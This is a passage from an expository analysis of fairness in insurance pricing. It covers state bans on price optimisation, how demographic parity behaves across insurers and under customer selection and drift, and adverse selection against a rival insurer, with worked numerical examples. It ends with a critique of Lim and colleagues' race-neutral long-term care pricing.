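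The House then narrowed the bill to property and casualty insurers. It also redefined price optimisation as charging customers according to their "price tolerance" in a way that leads to adjustments "that are not actuarially justified". The state's regulator had already disallowed it in a March 2024 bulletin, so the law mostly puts an existing rule into statute.

In an October 2026 bulletin, West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, warned that some insurers selling personal policies "may be using" price optimisation. Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*, reports that the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, denied that any American property and casualty insurer uses it, and that Hunter's office didn't explain what had prompted the warning, so it is unclear how common the practice is. Rabb says 11 other states issued similar directives more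 than a decade ago, but Insurance Journal's *Virginia Reminds Insurers* (2016) lists 19 jurisdictions that had done so by May 2016.

Some of these rules could also prohibit parity prices. Maryland's regulator defined price optimisation as essentially any practice of varying premiums by factors other than the risk of loss (Insurance Journal, *Price Optimization and Insurance*, 2026). Texas also requires insurers to base premiums on the cost of a customer's risk (San Angelo LIVE!, *Texas Insurers Warned Against Illegal 'Price Optimization' Practices*, 2026). The barycentre can charge a woman and a man with equal expected claims different premiums, which these rules prohibit if read literally, although regulators wrote them with profit in mind. Michigan's narrower wording doesn't prohibit the difference, because the barycentre doesn't use price tolerance.

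### One portfolio and the whole market

Even when the premiums an insurer charges satisfy parity, they do so only among its own customers. Suppose every woman in a market has an expected claim of 400 and every man 600, and two insurers both use the barycentre, each weighting the groups by their shares of its own portfolio.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 | 200 |
| Men | 200 | 800 |
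| Parity price for everyone | 440 | 560 |

A man pays 440 at insurer A and 560 at insurer B, although he costs 600 at both and they use the same method. Everyone at a given insurer pays the same, so parity holds exactly within each one, and a regulator who audited them separately would pass both. Parity fails across the market because 80% of women pay 440 and 80% of men pay 560, so women pay 464 on average and men pay 536.

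Lindholm and colleagues raised a related objection in 2022, using the permitted factor X₁ from their example. If X₁ predicts claims equally well at two companies but is correlated with the protected attribute at only one, parity lets only the other company use X₁ in its prices without adjustment. They thought such a rule would distort the market.

The regulator could instead set the weights for the whole market. With equal weights on women and men, both insurers charge 500 and parity holds everywhere. But A's customers cost 440 on average and B's cost 560, so A gains 60 per policy and B loses 60. B would soon stop wanting men as customers. A would have to pay B 60,000 to make the rule neutral between them. Risk equalisation schemes, like the one in Irish health insurance, make this kind of transfer.

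A market-wide rule also needs an agreed reference population. At a price of 500, women pay 100 more than their claims cost and men 100 less, and these transfers cancel only if the groups are equally large. If women make up 60% of the population, premiums exceed claims by 20 per policy. In their tariff-class example, Hansen and colleagues also found that changing the assumed shares of the protected groups in the reference population changed which group targets balanced, even though the portfolio and its classes stayed the same.

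### Selection and drift

An insurer's customers are the people who accepted its quotes, and acceptance can depend on both the price and the protected attribute. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men ask for a quote, and the insurer offers 300 to half of each sex and 500 to the other half, so the quotes satisfy parity. At 300, 80% of each sex buy. At 500, 60% of the men buy but only 40% of the women, perhaps because a rival makes them a better offer.

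| | Buy at 300 | Buy at 500 | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 200 | 367 |
| Men | 400 | 300 | 386 |

The quotes satisfied parity, but the portfolio now does not. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which parity holds among buyers but not among everyone who asked for a quote. Selection also affects the ranks. A woman in the middle of this insurer's female customers may be well below the middle of all women looking for cover, and the barycentre prices her by her rank among the insurer's customers.

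Parity can also be lost while the pricing formula stays the same. The transformed-age price for the health portfolio adds five years to women's ages and subtracts five from men's. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in younger men, and men's average age falls from 45 to 42 with the same spread. If the insurer keeps the old age adjustments, men's transformed ages average 37 and women's 40. Men then pay 38.7 on average, while women still pay 41.2. This gap of 2.5 is more than three-quarters of the 3.2 gap under the unawareness price in the original portfolio.

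Recalculating the map restores parity but makes premiums less stable. The insurer would now shift each sex by 3.5 years instead of five. This matches a 30-year-old woman with men of 37 instead of 40, and her premium falls from 40 to 38.5 although nothing about her or her expected claims has changed. An insurer that recalculates every year has to explain such changes, but parity lapses if it never recalculates. The guarantee for post-processing does not apply here, because it assumes that future customers come from the same distribution as the sample.

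### A parity insurer and a rival

Customers also react to prices, so an insurer that charges parity prices risks adverse selection. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) notes that insurers lose money if they don't divide their customers as finely as a rival does.

Suppose two insurers compete for everyone in the health portfolio, and neither uses sex when it quotes. Insurer A charges the parity price based on distance from age 40. Insurer B charges the unawareness price, and everyone chooses the cheaper insurer.

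| Age | Price at A | Price at B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43.8 | 36.4 | B |
| 35 | 41.2 | 43.7 | A |
| 45 | 41.2 | 38.8 | B |
| 60 | 43.8 | 51.2 | A |
| 65 | 35.0 | 55.8 | A |

B's price equals the expected claim at each age, so B breaks even. A charges the average expected claim of two ages equally far from 40, and keeps only customers of the age with the higher expected claim. These are roughly the customers aged 31 to 40 and those over 49. By numerical integration, they pay 41.25 on average and claim about 45.3, so A loses about 4 per policy, or a tenth of its premium income.

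A has also lost parity without changing its prices, because its remaining customers between 31 and 40 are mostly women and those over 49 are mostly men. Of its female customers, 83% pay between 40 and 42.2, compared with 41% of its male customers. If A raises every price by 4 to cover its loss, more of its customers will find B cheaper. If it copies B's prices, it will stop losing money but give up parity.

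The example exaggerates the effect, since many people don't compare prices at every renewal. (Price optimisation would charge these customers more.) But the mechanism doesn't require B to discriminate directly, so a ban on using sex in pricing doesn't prevent it.

People can also drop their cover altogether, which harms them as well as the insurer. In the earlier market, women cost 400 and men 600, there are equal numbers of each, and everyone is charged 500. Suppose everyone would pay up to 50 more than their expected claim to be rid of the risk. Cover is then worth only 450 to a woman, so women go without it, and the price for the remaining men rises to 600. Each woman loses the 50 by which the value of cover to her exceeded its cost, and men gain nothing. The remaining portfolio satisfies parity trivially, since it contains no women.

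If people would instead pay up to 150 above their expected claim, women would keep buying cover at 500. Parity would then move 100 from each woman to each man, and the two groups together would lose nothing. The welfare loss from a parity price therefore depends on how much the people who overpay value their cover, as well as on how much they overpay.

Supporters of parity can reply that the law often makes cover compulsory, as it usually does for motor liability. This prevents the loss in the last example, because women can't drop their cover. They still pay 50 more than the cover is worth to them, and lawmakers have to justify that transfer. Compulsory cover doesn't help insurer A, whose customers switched to B without dropping their cover.

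A rule that binds every insurer helps A, because if B also has to charge by how far a customer's age is from 40, no customer can save by switching. But both insurers would still rather have a 20-year-old, who pays 43.8 and costs 36.4, than a 65-year-old, who pays 35 and costs 55.8. They could pursue younger customers through advertising or policy design. Compulsory cover and a common rule therefore limit adverse selection, but without payments between insurers, each still has a reason to avoid some customers.

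### Policies priced from several rates

Long-term care insurance pays people who can no longer look after themselves. Insurers can't price it from one expected claim, so they estimate how likely a customer is to become disabled, recover or die at each age, and combine these rates into a premium. The premium may apply for decades, so Lim and colleagues argue that insurers should deal with fairness when they first set it.

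The method estimates each rate with a regression. Someone who is healthy from age 70.5 and becomes disabled at 71.9 adds 1.4 years at risk and one event to the data for the rate of becoming disabled, and 1.4 years and no event to the data for the rate of dying while healthy. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean equal to the rate multiplied by the time at risk. An insurer can therefore apply an existing fairness method to each rate.

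Lim and colleagues tested this on the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years, using data from 1998 to 2020. They counted people as disabled if they had difficulty with at least two of six daily activities or had cognitive impairment. The policy pays $1 for each year of disability in return for a single premium at age x:

Premium = Σ_t 1.03^(−t) · P(disabled at age x + t | healthy at age x)

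The sum runs up to age 110. The protected attribute was race, in three categories: white, Black and other. Race was the third strongest predictor in the model, after age and years of education. They priced the policy for people aged 50 to 80 without serious health conditions and compared three premiums, calculated from rates that

- included race,
- left race out,
- averaged the race-specific rates, using each group's share of the sample, as in the discrimination-free price.

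The racial gap in average premiums was widest when the rates included race. Leaving race out narrowed the gap, and the averaged rates narrowed it further but didn't close it. The averaged rates mostly narrowed the gap between Black and white customers, while the gap between the "other" group and white customers hardly changed. Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the direct effects of the other factors. This is plausible, but they compared smoothed premium curves by eye and didn't measure the gap. The survey also covers the general population, so an insurer's own customers might differ.

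Averaging rates isn't the same as averaging premiums. In a simplified disability policy, the premium per dollar of benefit is the chance of becoming disabled multiplied by the expected years of disability. One group has a 20% chance and four years, and an equally large group has a 40% chance and two years, so each group's premium is 0.8. Averaging the chances and the years first gives 30% and three years, so everyone pays 0.9. This premium doesn't depend on guessing anyone's group, but it overcharges both groups by an eighth.

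Demographic parity can fail even when each rate is independent of the protected attribute. The same simplified product, with a benefit of $10,000 a year, can serve as an example.

| Customers | Chance of disability | Expected years | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | 10% | 2 | $2,000 |
| Half of the women | 30% | 4 | $12,000 |
| Half of the men | 10% | 4 | $4,000 |
| Half of the men | 30% | 2 | $6,000 |

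Half of each sex has a 10% chance of disability and half has 30%, so this rate is independent of sex. The expected duration of a disability is also independent of sex. But women pay $7,000 on average and men $5,000, because a high chance goes with a long duration for women and a short one for men. The premium is guaranteed to satisfy parity if the rates are jointly independent of sex, meaning that each combination of rates is equally common among women and men. For example, if a quarter of each sex had each of the four combinations, all four premiums would be equally common in both groups.

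The transport version of Lim and colleagues' method meets this condition, since it calculates every rate from the same transformed factors. So does their main adversarial version, which trains one network to summarise each customer's factors and one adversary to keep that summary independent of race, then predicts every rate from the summary and age. In an appendix, they describe a version with a separate summary and adversary for each rate, which they say also gives parity. The example above shows that this doesn't follow, because each summary can be independent of race while the summaries together reveal it.

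All three versions aim for parity only at a fixed purchase age, so if women tend to buy at 55 and men at 70, their actual premiums can still differ. This difference would probably be small in the survey data, where premiums varied little with age because older people are more likely to become disabled but also die sooner.

An insurer could avoid both problems by applying the barycentre to the final premium instead of the rates. Lim and colleagues considered correcting the expected value of the payments, but preferred to correct the rates because insurers estimate rates and can use the same ones for several products. An insurer that corrected premiums would need a separate correction for each product and would have to know each applicant's race to give a quote.
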